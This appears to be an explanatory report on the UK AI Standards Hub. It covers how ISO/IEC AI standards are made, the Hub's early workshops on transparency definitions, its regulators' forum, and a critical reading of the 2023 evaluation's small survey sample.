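# The UK AI Standards Hub's webinars, workshops and stakeholder forums

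## What the Hub is and why it set out to widen participation

The AI Standards Hub is a British partnership that helps people understand, use and shape technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI). It opened in October 2022. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, set it up with the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), and the UK government supports it. The Hub keeps a public database of AI standards and offers online courses, but much of its work is hosting webinars, workshops, online discussion threads, a forum for regulators and, since 2025, a yearly global summit.

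Committees elsewhere, not the Hub, write the standards. The Hub's founders thought that some groups were largely missing from these committees. How a webinar or workshop can address this depends on how the committees work.

### What an AI standard is

*Standards at a glance*, the AI Standards Hub's introduction for newcomers, defines a standard fairly narrowly. A standard is a document that sets out common rules, guidelines or characteristics for some activity, and that a recognised body has approved after building consensus. Its use is normally voluntary. The definition excludes professional codes and companies' internal rules.

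AI standards come in different kinds. ISO/IEC 22989 defines concepts and terminology. ISO/IEC 42001 lists what an organisation needs to manage its AI responsibly, including a policy, a risk assessment and internal audits. Jones and Tan (2023), two BSI managers, present 42001 in their slide deck *Formal AI Standardization* as the first such standard that an organisation can be certified against.

Voluntary standards can still affect people who never chose to adopt them. The European Union's AI Act leaves much of its detail to European standards, and ANEC, a European consumer body, points out that the working groups drafting them take important decisions on privacy, accuracy, transparency and what counts as "unwanted bias". These decisions are partly technical and partly about whose interests count, which is the main reason it matters who takes part in the drafting.

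Bodies that write standards are called standards development organisations (SDOs). The two that matter most here are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Both have one member per country, and BSI is the UK's member at ISO. In 2017 ISO and IEC created a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42. Jones and Tan counted 37 participating countries and 22 observers on it in 2023. BSI runs a national committee, ART/1, which "mirrors" SC 42 by working out the British position and supplying British experts. ART/1 does the same for JTC 21, the AI committee of the European bodies CEN and CENELEC.

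### How ISO and IEC make a standard

ISO divides the work into six stages. "Participating members" are the national bodies that have signed up to take an active part in the relevant committee.

| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies on the committee vote over three months on whether to start the project | A simple majority of participating members, with at least five offering active support and naming experts |
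| Working drafts | A working group of experts writes one draft after another | Consensus among the experts |
| Committee draft | Participating members comment and vote, sometimes on several successive drafts | Consensus on the technical content |
| Draft international standard | All ISO members vote and comment over three months, and gather comments at home | Two-thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
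| Final draft | All ISO members cast a yes-or-no vote over two months | The same thresholds |
| Publication | ISO publishes the text | |

If all 37 participating countries on SC 42 voted yes or no, 25 would have to be in favour. Britain has one vote. ISO and IEC define consensus as requiring the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important interest, but not necessarily unanimity. A small group that objects persistently and with reasons can therefore have influence out of proportion to its size, provided that it takes part.

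Developing a standard can take years. An older ISO planning sheet allows three years for a project by default and two on an accelerated track. Standards bodies generally review published standards at least every five years, though AI standards are likely to need revision more often, according to the AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*.

By the time a draft international standard opens for public comment, a working group has settled on what it considers the best technical solution, and the participating countries have agreed on the content. Outsiders who comment at that point can get a definition corrected or a clause rewritten, but they are unlikely to change what the standard is about.

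### Where an outsider can enter

The easiest way to take part is public comment, when anyone may send remarks on a draft standard. According to BSI's *Who we are and what we do*, a person registers on BSI's website, reads the draft and comments on it section by section, marking each comment as general, technical or editorial. Registration is free, as FIS, a trade body, said of one draft in 2021. BSI promises that the relevant experts will consider every comment, and advises people to suggest alternative wording because a constructive proposal is more likely to be accepted. BSI also takes comments on proposals for new standards, so people can influence a standard before anyone drafts it, though they have only an outline to comment on.

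There is no fee for commenting, but it takes expertise. The reader has to follow a technical text, find the sentence that causes the problem and write a better one. Drafts also rely on other standards, which the reader may have to buy. Comments from the British public reach the international working group only indirectly. They inform the British vote and the remarks that go with it, and other countries then have to be persuaded.

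People who join ART/1 have more say but must contribute much more. BSI's *Committee Member Role Description* mentions three to four meetings a year when a committee has active projects, generally on weekdays between nine and five, with reading and discussion in between. Members need relevant knowledge or experience and the ability to build consensus; some knowledge of standards is desirable but not required. A member may become a UK delegate, who represents the committee's view at an international meeting, or a UK expert in a working group. ISO treats working-group members as independent experts rather than national delegates, so a UK expert can argue their own case while the first drafts are still open to change.

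BSI's policy for committee members describes the role as "unpaid" and "voluntary", so somebody else has to fund the hours. Water UK, which nominates people to BSI committees for the water industry, expects its nominees' employers to cover their time and expenses. A large technology company can treat this as a business cost, but a start-up or a charity with four staff loses a working day each time someone takes part. BSI's *The benefits of getting involved in developing standards*, a brochure for would-be members, told applicants that a nominating organisation would normally support them, which favours people who already belong to one. BSI's current guidance, *How you can help create the standards that make society better*, also welcomes individual experts, and applicants fill in a form rather than wait for an invitation.

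The volume of work is also a barrier. In June 2026 the page for BSI's *ART/1* listed 110 items in progress and 45 published. No small organisation can follow all of them, and choosing the two or three drafts that matter to its members takes some knowledge of the field. According to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, written for privacy and AI governance professionals, participants also need diplomacy and patience.

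In 2023, before the Hub had had much time to change who took part, ART/1 had 118 expert members, according to Jones and Tan. Their chart of where members came from, read in the order of its legend, gives academic and research institutions 24 per cent, large enterprises 18, individual experts 16, small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) 14 and non-profits 4. The chart is only a rough guide, because all nine shares are even numbers, as one would expect if it covered about 50 members rather than all 118. On these figures, the gap in participation is clearest for non-profits, while SMEs were a visible minority and large enterprises were far from a majority. ANEC describes a greater imbalance at European level, where industry sends the vast majority of the experts who draft AI standards and civil society sends few.

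Civil society organisations can also take part at the international level through SC 42, which grants "liaison" status to outside organisations. ISO's list of these includes Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation, Small Business Standards and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. This helps large federations with staff who specialise in standards, but does little for a local advice charity.

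### How the Hub came about

The Hub began as UK government policy. The *National AI Strategy*, a ten-year plan from September 2021, had three aims: to invest in the long-term needs of AI, to spread its benefits across sectors and regions, and to get the national and international governance of AI right. Standards came under the third aim.

On 12 January 2022 ministers announced a pilot of the Hub. The UK government's press release, *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence*, named The Alan Turing Institute as leader, with support from BSI and NPL. The pilot was to gather information on standards in an accessible form, bring the AI community together through workshops, events and an online platform, create training materials, and explore work with similar initiatives abroad. Chris Philp, then the technology minister, said, "We want the UK to lead the world in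 developing AI standards."

To find out what people wanted, the partners held six roundtables in 2022, one each for established AI developers, large companies that buy AI, start-ups, regulators, civil society and consumer groups, and experts who already worked with SDOs. They also surveyed more than 300 interested individuals. The AI Standards Hub reported in its launch post that people thought AI standards highly relevant and wanted to use and develop them, but that most had very little experience of standardisation. People in every group had given standards less thought than the importance they attached to them would suggest. Because the survey reached people who were already interested, it does not measure demand among the wider public, but it is decent evidence that some willing people did not know how to begin.

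The Hub opened on 12 October 2022 with a launch event and a working website. In Computer Weekly's *Turing launches government-backed AI standards information hub*, Scott Steedman of BSI called the forthcoming ISO/IEC 42001 one of the most important AI standards for businesses of all sizes. The Hub's pilot ran for its first six months, to March 2023. *AI Standards Hub Evaluation 2023* (Taylor, Caeiro and Pagnacco, 2023), an independent review that the government commissioned, reports that the pilot received about £1.3 million in public seed funding, in addition to substantial contributions in kind from the partners. The money came through what is now the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which also gave strategic direction.

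The Turing Institute coordinated the pilot and contributed research on AI and its effects on society. NPL brought expertise in measurement, which a standard needs if anyone is to test whether a system is accurate or robust. BSI brought knowledge of the standards process and, more importantly, runs the committee, ART/1. The Hub cannot appoint anyone to ART/1, but BSI takes part whenever the Hub plans an event. The UK Accreditation Service, which assesses testing and certification bodies, joined later.

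### What the Hub promised

The Hub organises its work into four pillars. The observatory consists of the standards database and libraries of related policy documents. Knowledge and training covers e-learning and live courses on how SDOs work and what good practice involves. Research and analysis produces surveys of the field, studies of gaps and policy recommendations.

Most of the events belong to the remaining pillar, community and collaboration. Under it, the AI Standards Hub promises to bring people from different groups together, through workshops, other live events and online forums, to coordinate and solve problems. The stated purposes are to identify priorities and challenges, develop shared strategies and build consensus around best practices. They do not include seats on committees. The training pillar comes closest to that, with its aim of equipping people "to actively contribute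 to the development of standards".

Widening participation is part of the Hub's overall mission, which sits above its four pillars. One of the Hub's goals is "increasing multi-stakeholder involvement in AI standards development". It will also give "special consideration to stakeholder segments that are traditionally underrepresented" in that work, including civil society organisations and SMEs. The law firm DLA Piper summarised much the same aims in October 2022, so they date from at least then. The launch post also listed academic researchers as underrepresented, although they form the largest group in ART/1's chart.

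The Hub argues for wider participation on grounds of quality as much as fairness. Its *Participating in standards development* calls broad participation an important precondition for standards that are sound and effective and that meet society's needs. The paper also acknowledges that smaller organisations such as charities and SMEs struggle to contribute and stay involved, even where SDOs have committed to including them.

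The aim of widening participation is hard to judge, partly because it has no target number or date, so any increase would technically meet it. The Hub also pursues Philp's ambition for British leadership, which can advance without widening participation. For example, ten more engineers from large British firms on SC 42's working groups would strengthen the UK's voice but would not bring in anyone from civil society.

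### Four things an event can do

"Participation" can mean anything from watching a recording to drafting a clause, so it helps to separate what an event may achieve.

- It can inform people. They leave knowing what a standard covers, or when a draft opens for comment. Attendance figures show at most that they had the chance.
- It can connect them. A charity meets a BSI committee manager, or two start-ups find that the same draft worries them both. Evidence would be contact that carries on after the day itself.
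- It can collect their views. For this to count as influence, somebody has to write the views down and carry them to a body that is still able to change the text.
- It can bring them into a committee. Somebody who was outside ART/1 or a working group applies, joins and keeps turning up.

An event may do several of these at once, and informing people is often a necessary start. But only two of them, collecting views and bringing people into a committee, count as involvement in standards development as the Hub's aim words it. A workshop that feeds comments into one draft affects that draft but leaves the committee's membership unchanged, whereas a new member can take part in every later draft.

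The four also require different resources. The Hub's early consultation found a shortage of experience, which a good webinar or training day can partly address. A small charity may instead stay off ART/1 because the working days are unpaid, and an event doesn't change that unless somebody offers to pay for them.

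## The first webinars, workshops and forum discussions, 2022–2023

The Hub held its launch event at Kings Place in London in October 2022. Taylor and colleagues counted 108 people in the room and 916 online. Damian Collins, who had succeeded Philp as technology minister, gave the opening remarks, and two panels discussed why standards need many kinds of participant and how they can help make AI trustworthy. According to the Hub's review of its first year, the panellists came from two business groups (the Confederation of British Industry and techUK), three regulators, the innovation agency Digital Catapult, the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and the Institute for the Future of Work. The Institute for the Future of Work, a research institute, was the closest to a civil society organisation among them.

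In the second half of the day, the Hub launched its first programme of events, on "trustworthy AI", a term covering qualities such as transparency, safety, security and reliability. The partners chose this theme after consulting more than 100 people, who wanted help with questions of trustworthiness common to many industries. The programme consisted of four webinars, three workshops, two training sessions and some online discussions. One webinar, on European standards and the EU's AI Act, drew nearly 500 viewers, including those who watched it later.

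The programme's work on transparency and explainability is the best documented. Participants rewrote definitions from two draft standards, and the Hub published their versions. Both standards have since come out, so readers can compare the participants' wording with the final definitions.

### Rewriting two drafts

A two-hour webinar on 8 December 2022 introduced three standards on AI transparency (what people can find out about a system) and explainability (whether they can understand why it behaved as it did). The people writing the standards gave most of the presentations.

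Alan Winfield described IEEE 7001, from the engineers' professional body IEEE. He had chaired the group that wrote it. The standard, already published by then, sets measurable levels of transparency for autonomous systems and distinguishes five groups of people who need information about them. The other two documents were early drafts from Working Group 3 of SC 42, which deals with trustworthiness. Rania Wazir, the editor of ISO/IEC 12792, presented it as a common vocabulary for the information that an organisation might disclose about an AI system. Lauriane Aufrant presented ISO/IEC TS 6254, a survey and classification of methods for explaining AI systems. ISO and IEC use technical specifications (TS) for subjects still under technical development.

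The AI Standards Hub also used the webinar to recruit people for a workshop. Its *Towards transparent and explainable AI* (2022) announced that places would be limited and that webinar attendees would get priority.

The workshop took place at The Alan Turing Institute from noon to five on Wednesday 11 January 2023. It was free and required no experience of standards, and the Hub sent out preparatory reading. Attending took far less commitment than joining ART/1, but it still took half a working day and a trip to London. The AI Standards Hub's *Event review* reports 21 attendees from companies, government and regulators, civil society and academia. It gives no figures for each group, so the number from charities or small firms is unknown.

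The workshop took place while the experts were still free to rewrite the document. The Hub's database entry, AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC CD TS 6254*, dates the start of the document's formal draft stage to 16 June 2023, five months after the workshop. The results also had an unusually direct route to the experts, because the workshop's two facilitators, Aufrant and Adam Leon Smith, were both working on the standards in Working Group 3 and could take the results there themselves, without going through a British vote.

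Most of the discussion was about definitions. The participants started from the working group's current drafts and amended them. The AI Standards Hub's *Output from workshop on ISO/IEC standards for AI transparency and explainability* gives the results:

- **Transparency** was the availability to stakeholders of "meaningful, faithful, comprehensive, accessible and understandable information" about relevant aspects of an AI system. A note explained that these aspects could include its life cycle, how it works and its effects on people.
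- **Interpretability** was how easily a stakeholder can comprehend what the system is for, why it behaves as it does, whether it is working properly and how different inputs could change the outcome.
- **Explainability** had two definitions. One, labelled "policy", was the ability to give stakeholders useful explanatory information beyond the system's results. The other, labelled "algorithms", was the system's own capability to produce correct reasons for its behaviour.

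### "Faithful" or "truthful"

The Hub posted these definitions on its online forum and invited comments until 1 February, after which it would send a final version to Working Group 3. Three people commented, and Smith replied to each.

The liveliest disagreement was over the word "faithful", which the workshop had preferred to "truthful" as a description of the information. One commenter, who had evidently been at the workshop, now had second thoughts. They argued that "truthful" demands more of whoever supplies the information, who must bring out the facts and not merely represent them honestly. For example, a developer who passed on its own mistaken test results in good faith would arguably be faithful but not truthful. The commenter suggested using both words and recording the reasons for the choice. Another commenter preferred "trustworthy", which the first rejected because honesty is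 only one of the things that inspire trust.

Smith changed the word "for now" to "truthful" and added a note about the debate. The first commenter had also found the labels "algorithms" and "policy" too narrow. Smith agreed that "AI system" seemed a good replacement for "algorithms" and promised to discuss "policy" with ISO/IEC.

Of the other two commenters, one wanted the standards to cover accuracy, reliability and safety. Smith answered that a different standard, ISO/IEC 25059, covered these qualities for AI systems as a whole, and that he would informally pass on what the workshop had said about the accuracy of explanations. The other wanted a sharper distinction between interpretability and explainability. This commenter considered a model interpretable if experts in the subject can fairly easily predict its output from its input, and took explainability to mean analysing an opaque model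 afterwards. Smith said he would represent this view in the working group but expected the experts there to find exceptions.

In this exchange, one person's comment changed the text and overturned a preference that the whole workshop had recorded. The thread shows no sign that anyone asked the other participants. According to the AI Standards Hub's *Towards transparent and explainable AI* (2023), the facilitators shared the outcomes with the working group. But the thread does not include the final version, and the post at the top still has "faithful", so it is unclear which wording the working group received.

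### What became of the definitions

The transparency standard reached the public comment stage in 2024, when ISO/IEC (2024) put a full draft to a vote from 23 April to 16 July. In *BS EN ISO/IEC 12792*, on the Hub's website, BSI manager Serwano invited readers to comment. He mentioned that the draft had been the focus of the previous year's workshop but did not credit the workshop with any of the wording.

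The definitions clause of the 2024 draft covered 15 terms, including "carbon footprint" and "confidential data", but not transparency, which the workshop had defined. National bodies voted on the final draft in June and July 2025, and the standard was published that November. It is also a European standard, which BSI had to adopt as a British one by May 2026. The published version (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines 16 terms, but still not transparency. It relies on ISO/IEC 22989, the general standard on AI terminology, for any term it does not define.

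TS 6254 had appeared two months earlier, in September 2025, and does define both transparency and explainability.

| Term | Workshop's proposal, January 2023 | Published standards, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Stakeholders have information that is meaningful, faithful (later "truthful"), comprehensive, accessible and understandable | Relevant stakeholders have "appropriate" information made available to them (12792) or communicated to them (TS 6254) |
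| Explainability | Two definitions: the ability to give people useful explanatory information, and the system's capability to produce correct reasons for its behaviour | One definition: a property of the system that lets a given audience comprehend the reasons for its behaviour (TS 6254) |
| Interpretability | How easily a stakeholder can comprehend the system's purpose, behaviour and performance | Not separated from explainability (TS 6254) |

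Neither standard adopted the workshop's proposal on transparency. Both take their definition from ISO/IEC 22989, which dates from 2022, before the workshop met. TS 6254 makes one change, replacing "made available" with "communicated". The new wording is slightly more demanding, but the participants had not asked for it, and their own definition began with the word "availability".

Under the workshop's wording, a user could object that a disclosure was misleading or unreadable, whereas "appropriate" leaves much more to the organisation making the disclosure. ISO/IEC 12792 also allows an organisation to weigh the costs and benefits of each item, and gives proprietary source code as an example of something not appropriate to release. The published version of TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) accepts that an explanation for end users may put comprehension ahead of "faithfulness" to the system's inner workings.

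The working group may have left the proposal out for a procedural reason, since a new definition of transparency would have made 12792 conflict with the terminology standard it relies on. If so, the workshop spent much of its afternoon on a question that was already nearly settled. The list of things to disclose was probably more open to change, and charities and consumer groups can contribute a lot on the topics it covers, including labour practices, consumer needs and the origins of datasets. Even between the 2024 draft and publication, the committee created separate sections for the limits on disclosure and the goals of transparency, and replaced an annex on language data with one on stakeholders' roles.

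Explainability is harder to judge. The published definition resembles what the workshop called interpretability, since both are about a person understanding the reasons for a system's behaviour. Both texts include methods of analysis and visualisation as well as explanations. But the participants were editing an existing draft, with help from one of the people writing it, and the shared phrases may already have been in it. Settling this would require comparing the working group's drafts from just before and after January 2023.

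TS 6254 also does not separate explainability from interpretability, although the workshop had done so and one commenter wanted a sharper distinction. Parts of that commenter's scheme appear under other names. The document defines "intrinsic interpretability", "post hoc explanation" and "simulatability" (a person's ability to work out a system's output in their head). Researchers were using all three ideas well before the workshop, so their inclusion is poor evidence that the comment had any effect.

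The workshop therefore collected views and passed them to people who could still change the text, which many consultations fail to do. Nothing in the published standards shows that the workshop changed them, but Smith's informal feedback could have influenced an argument inside the working group without leaving a public record.

### The online forum

Three comments was a good response for the Hub's forum. BSI opened a thread called *Safety, security and resilience* with a general invitation to suggest problems and relevant standards. It received one reply, which referred to a government study of AI and product safety. The forum on the database page for TS 6254 also has one comment, in which a user praises the standard's relevance and calls for its wider use but suggests no changes.

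Posting requires a free account, but more than 1,500 people had registered by the Hub's first anniversary, so a shortage of members does not explain the lack of discussion. The transparency thread may have been more active because it gave people a specific text to correct, a deadline and an expert who answered them. People new to standards will generally find it easier to object to a text's wording than to identify a gap in the field. This explanation is only a guess, since there are so few threads to compare.

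### Safety, security and resilience

BSI led a separate part of the trustworthy AI programme, on safety, security and resilience. Participants in its "discovery workshop" had no draft to amend. Jackson explained in *Exploring safe, secure, resilient, and trustworthy AI* that BSI used interviews and workshops to ask "key industry stakeholders" how they approached these qualities, what got in their way and what might help.

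Participants found safety the hardest of the three to define, because it could mean how an organisation deploys a system or what happens to people as a result. In one example, an American insurer's training data linked postcodes with risk, and people in certain areas received worse credit scores and were refused loans. The system had found a correlation, as intended, but that didn't settle whether anyone should have used that correlation. Participants thought security was better understood because cybersecurity standards already existed, although AI adds new problems, such as stickers on a stop sign that fool a self-driving car. They associated resilience mainly with consistent outputs.

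On 23 March 2023, BSI presented its findings at the AI Standards Hub's webinar *Enabling trustworthy AI* (2023), with the Standards Council of Canada. Such research can help a standards body decide what to work on next, but Jackson names no draft or proposal in her account that resulted from it. She wrote that BSI was considering "solution packs" for particular uses of AI, to make people more aware of existing standards. The work also did little for civil society because it focused on industry.

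### Certification bodies and ISO/IEC 42001

In December 2022, BSI and the UK Accreditation Service brought together certification bodies, the firms that audit organisations against a standard and issue certificates, to discuss ISO/IEC 42001. This standard for managing AI within an organisation was then open for public comment.

Certification bodies usually wait until a standard is in wide use before they design a scheme around it. McGarr, in *Pioneering new certification body engagement with ISO/IEC 42001*, described the session as an attempt to involve them much earlier. BSI wanted to find out whether the draft would work for these bodies and their customers, explain why the standard mattered, and pass the feedback to ART/1.

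The firms sent comments beforehand and worked through them together at the workshop, with committee members present. Many of the comments were questions about what a term meant, and discussion cleared some of these up. Participants then had time to consult colleagues and meet again before the deadline. BSI passed the agreed comments to ART/1, and each firm could still submit its own comments through the usual website.

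This session fitted into the formal process better than the transparency workshop had, because it took place during an official comment period and a national committee was waiting for the results. The same arrangement could help newcomers, since a committee member could tell them whether they had misread a clause before they spent time objecting to it. But the people who benefited here were professional users of standards with a commercial interest in this one. McGarr does not report how many comments ART/1 accepted, or whether any of them changed the international text.

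### The forum for regulators

The AI Standards Forum for UK Regulators was created to bring regulators together regularly to consider how AI standards might support their work. Its meetings combined expert talks with discussion among the regulators.

The partners designed it after two roundtables and a set of surveys early in the pilot. According to Taylor and colleagues, regulators said their two main problems were that they did not understand standards well enough and lacked the time to influence them. The meetings could help directly with the first problem but less with the second, although an expert briefing may save a regulator from following every draft itself.

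The forum met three times during the pilot. Participation rose from 21 people to 71, who came from 25 regulatory bodies, and by the Hub's first anniversary the forum was reaching more than 30 bodies. Regulators' involvement can affect how much a standard matters, because a regulator that understands a standard is better placed to refer to it in guidance to companies. Attending the forum did not give regulators a place on a standards committee, and they are not among the groups the Hub calls underrepresented.

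## What the 2023 evaluation found about who took part

DSIT commissioned an independent review of the pilot from Oxford Information Labs, a consultancy that specialises in internet governance. Taylor and colleagues completed the review in July 2023 and found the pilot "widely successful". Their review has plenty of figures on how many people the Hub reached, but much less on who they were or whether they went on to help write standards.

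The pilot had lasted only six months, so the evaluators did not expect the Hub to have met its goals and counted any step towards them as positive. The Hub wanted a British AI community that knows about standards and can influence them, international recognition for the UK's voice, and standards that support AI governance and innovation. These goals included little about who should take part and did not mention charities or small firms, although the Hub's training aimed to bring more of both into standards development organisations (SDOs).

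### Where the evidence came from

The evaluators had four main sources:

- DSIT surveyed the Hub's users between 15 February and 15 March 2023 and received 29 responses. That is 3.34 per cent of the 869 people who opened an account during the pilot.
- DSIT also interviewed 16 participants from a range of sectors, five of whom asked to remain anonymous.
- Oxford Information Labs sent a questionnaire to DSIT and the three partners.
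- The partners supplied documents, including the six monitoring reports they had written for DSIT. The Turing Institute added case studies and the results of focus groups.

The evaluators questioned only DSIT and the partners, whose own work was under review. DSIT, which had funded and helped to steer the pilot, questioned the Hub's users. A charity that hopes for government support has some reason to be polite when a government department asks its opinion, though the users' answers may still be honest.

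### How many people the Hub reached

By the Turing Institute's count, the Hub held 13 events during the pilot, with 801 live attendees in total. The recordings had over 500 views. The newsletter had 1,030 subscribers, and about 15,100 people visited the website.

The 801 cannot include the launch event, which drew more than 801 people. The evaluation lists three webinars, six workshops and three meetings of the regulators' forum, for a total of 12 events, or 13 with the launch. In another passage, it lists four webinars for the trustworthy AI programme alone. Taylor and colleagues do not reconcile these counts. By any of them, the average event had between 60 and 70 people. If people were counted once for each event they attended, the 801 represents fewer than 801 different people.

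The private sector was the largest group among the Hub's users, at 35.8 per cent, or roughly 310 of the 869 accounts. This share includes both start-ups and multinationals, so it does not measure how well the Hub reached SMEs. It is also based on website registrations, and some of the people who registered may never have attended an event.

### What 29 answers can show

The survey's results were favourable. Respondents ranked community and collaboration first among the Hub's four pillars, and placed events that help people give input on standards among the three most important things the Hub could do. The table gives four of the headline results, with percentages converted back into numbers of respondents.

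| What DSIT asked | Reported share with a positive view | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the Hub's information, resources or opportunities met expectations | 61% | 17 of 28 |
| Whether the Hub helps the UK AI community to influence and engage in standards development | 68% | 17 of 25 |
| Whether the Hub is a good place to collaborate and share knowledge | 82.4% | Apparently 14 of 17 |
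| Whether the Hub helps give the UK an internationally recognised voice in standards development | 67% | 16 of 24 |

The count in the third row is inferred from the percentage. With at most 29 respondents, only 14 out of 17 rounds to 82.4 per cent. If this is right, 12 of the 29 people did not answer the question, and the most favourable figure in the evaluation comes from 2 per cent of account holders.

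The other three results come from scores between 1 and 10. The evaluators called people who gave a 6 or more "promoters", those who gave a 5 "passives" and the rest "opponents". The labels resemble those of the Net Promoter Score, a common market-research method in which only people who give a 9 or 10 are promoters and a 6 counts as a negative answer. Without the individual scores, readers cannot tell whether the 17 people in the second row were enthusiastic or lukewarm.

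With 25 answers, one different answer would move the result by four percentage points. Even for a random sample of 25 account holders, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 68 per cent would run from about 48 to 83 per cent. This sample was not random, because people chose whether to reply. Taylor and colleagues warn that disengaged users were less likely to reply, which would make the results too favourable. They also advise caution with all the percentages.

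The evaluation gives two different results for the statement in the fourth row, about the UK's international voice, first 67 per cent of 24 people and then 56 per cent of 25. DSIT had asked three similar questions, about the UK's influence on standards, on market behaviour and on policy decisions. One of the two results probably belongs to another of these questions, but it is unclear which.

The survey is reasonable evidence that some users liked the Hub and valued meeting other people through it, but it cannot establish what most users thought. The 68 per cent figure is also from a question about the "UK AI community" rather than the respondent, so a person could agree without ever having tried to influence a standard.

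### What kept people out

Interviewees described standards development as "impenetrable" to people who did not already know it. One, from civil society, complained that standards organisations give newcomers no introduction and hand them "very boring documents", so only people with particular skills can take part. This person thought training like the Hub's let people go beyond "just turning up and casting a vote". Interviewees also found the international standards landscape "disorganised" and "excessively political".

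Participants told DSIT that people in most sectors never come across AI standards in their ordinary work, and that start-ups have few resources for keeping track of them. Many people got involved mainly to learn how to apply a standard. An event about using a standard may therefore attract people who would not come to one about drafting it, though the Hub would then have to interest them in drafting too.

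The interviewees generally thought the Hub helped. Those from civil society said it gave them useful contacts and insight into standards, and one wanted to see it "scaled". A private-sector interviewee liked that it engaged with more than "just Big Tech". But all of them had already found the Hub, so they were unlikely to include organisations that had never heard of it or had looked at the website and given up.

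Most of the complaints were about complexity. The evaluation has little on the cost of unpaid committee work. This may be because DSIT's interview questions were mostly about the Hub and how to improve it.

### What the partners thought had gone wrong

The partners were franker about participation than the headline figures suggest. They reported several problems to the evaluators and proposed ways of addressing them.

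| Problem | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| Little involvement from civil society | Training and other support to enable civil society organisations to contribute |
| More interest around London than elsewhere in the UK | Outreach beyond London, events in several cities and money to reimburse travel |
| Difficulty moving from discussion to collaboration | More funding for community projects |
| Uncertain funding after the pilot | A long-term plan with income from several sources |

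The remedy for civil society is based on the assumption that these organisations mainly lack knowledge, which the interviews partly support. The partners separately suggested a fellowship programme for taking part in standards development, which could also help with the unpaid hours if it paid the fellows or their employers. Taylor and colleagues give no details of how it would work. Two years later, in its project summary in the Paris Peace Forum's *AI Standards Hub* (2025), the Hub still noted that "efforts are needed to enhance participation from civil society".

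Reimbursing fares to events like the transparency workshop would help reduce the concentration of participants around London. Holding events in other cities would save people there much of the travelling time as well.

The 82.4 per cent of users who called the Hub a good place to collaborate were judging its suitability, while the partners were describing how hard it was to get any collaboration going, so both findings can be true. Participants asked for more interactive online discussions, support with their own projects, materials for non-specialists, content for particular sectors and practical guidance on applying standards. The evaluators endorsed the general aim of a larger and more diverse community, but warned that the Hub would have to choose among these requests and that nearly all of them would cost money.

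### The worry about money

The partners said that a six-month pilot with no certain funding afterwards had made it harder to set long-term goals. This matters for participation because a charity that learns about a draft at its first stage may need help again at the public comment stage, long after a six-month programme has ended.

The partners hoped that DSIT would keep contributing, but DSIT wanted them to take full ownership of the Hub and find a range of funders. It thought this would give the Hub more legitimacy and relieve pressure on public money. Yet DSIT also asked the partners to deal with the risk of underspending, which suggests that the short time horizon was a bigger problem during the pilot than the size of the budget.

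Taylor and colleagues made funding an immediate priority. They recommended that the partners spend the next six months planning for the following two to three years, possibly with help from professional fundraisers. They thought DSIT should either prepare an orderly exit or become a formal partner and pay part of the cost. They cautioned that raising money from users might mean adapting the Hub's strategy to their demands. Companies can generally pay more than charities, so this could draw the Hub away from the groups it had promised special consideration.

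### What nobody measured

The evaluation does not show how many people commented on a draft or joined a committee after using the Hub. DSIT asked survey respondents whether they had considered themselves engaged with the standardisation process before they found the Hub, but not what they had done since. The interviewers asked whether standards development "will benefit" from the Hub, which invites a prediction.

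During the pilot, the Hub recommended that people comment on four standards that were open for consultation, and it recorded 793 clicks through to the BSI website that hosts drafts. This is the nearest thing to a measure of how many people commented. Some of those visitors may have left comments, but others may have stopped at the registration page, and one person could account for several clicks.

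Better figures would not have been hard to get. BSI receives the comments on drafts and the applications to join ART/1, so it could have asked people how they had heard about the draft or the committee and what sort of organisation they came from. A follow-up email to workshop participants six months later would also have helped, although many would not have replied.

The partners wanted to measure their results more concretely, and gave as an example a rise in UK participation "by x%". The evaluators recommended a lighter system of indicators with targets, using the pilot's results as a baseline. That would work for attendance or website accounts, but the evaluation offers no baseline for comments and committee seats. The best available substitute is Jones and Tan's breakdown of ART/1's membership in 2023, which cannot show whether any members joined because of the Hub.

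### How the government used the results

The government published the evaluation on 19 October 2023. DSIT's summary on the publication page, *AI Standards Hub*, repeated the figures of 82.4 per cent, "nearly 70%" and 67 per cent without the number of respondents. It left out the partners' concern about civil society and did not respond to the recommendations.

Later coverage left out more of the figures' context. Electronic Specifier's *Independent report finds UK leads the way with AI Standards Hub* reported the view of "nearly 70% of participants", which was based on 17 of 25 people. According to MLex's *UK's AI Standards Hub shown to be having global influence, government says* (2023), the government said the Hub had helped to give the UK an internationally recognised voice. The evaluators had been more hesitant, writing that the Hub was only beginning to show signs of international impact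 and that its participants knew little about its work abroad.

DSIT later commissioned a second evaluation from the consultancy Europe Economics. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement site, lists the price as £49,860 and the contract period as 26 August 2025 to 27 February 2026. The contract (DSIT, *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form and Order Schedules)*) requires this "Phase 2" evaluation to cover April 2023 to March 2025 and to include case studies and in-depth interviews. An undated invitation to a survey for a DSIT evaluation, apparently this one, lists its topics as engagement, awareness, training and collaboration, which are much the same as in 2023.

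DSIT does not appear to have published the results. The government merged DSIT with the Department for Business and Trade in July 2026 (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026), so the merged department presumably now decides whether to publish them.

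## Sector workshops, consultation sessions and global summits, 2023–2026

Users of the pilot had asked for sector-specific content and practical help with applying standards, and the Hub's events in 2023 and 2024 partly met both requests. Its largest events since then have been two international summits. Participants were asked to comment on a draft standard at only one documented event after the pilot, a 90-minute online session in November 2025.

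### Webinars for businesses

On 28 July 2023 the Hub gave an introductory webinar for BridgeAI, a £100 million programme to help British businesses adopt AI. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, runs the programme, which focuses on agriculture, construction, the creative industries and transport. According to the AI Standards Hub's *BridgeAI*, the webinar introduced the Hub's resources and the field of AI standards, and participants could say which future activities would help them. They could therefore influence the Hub's programme, but not a standard. Innovate UK Business Connect's *BridgeAI*, the invitation sent to businesses, described this opportunity as "Shape our offering around your needs".

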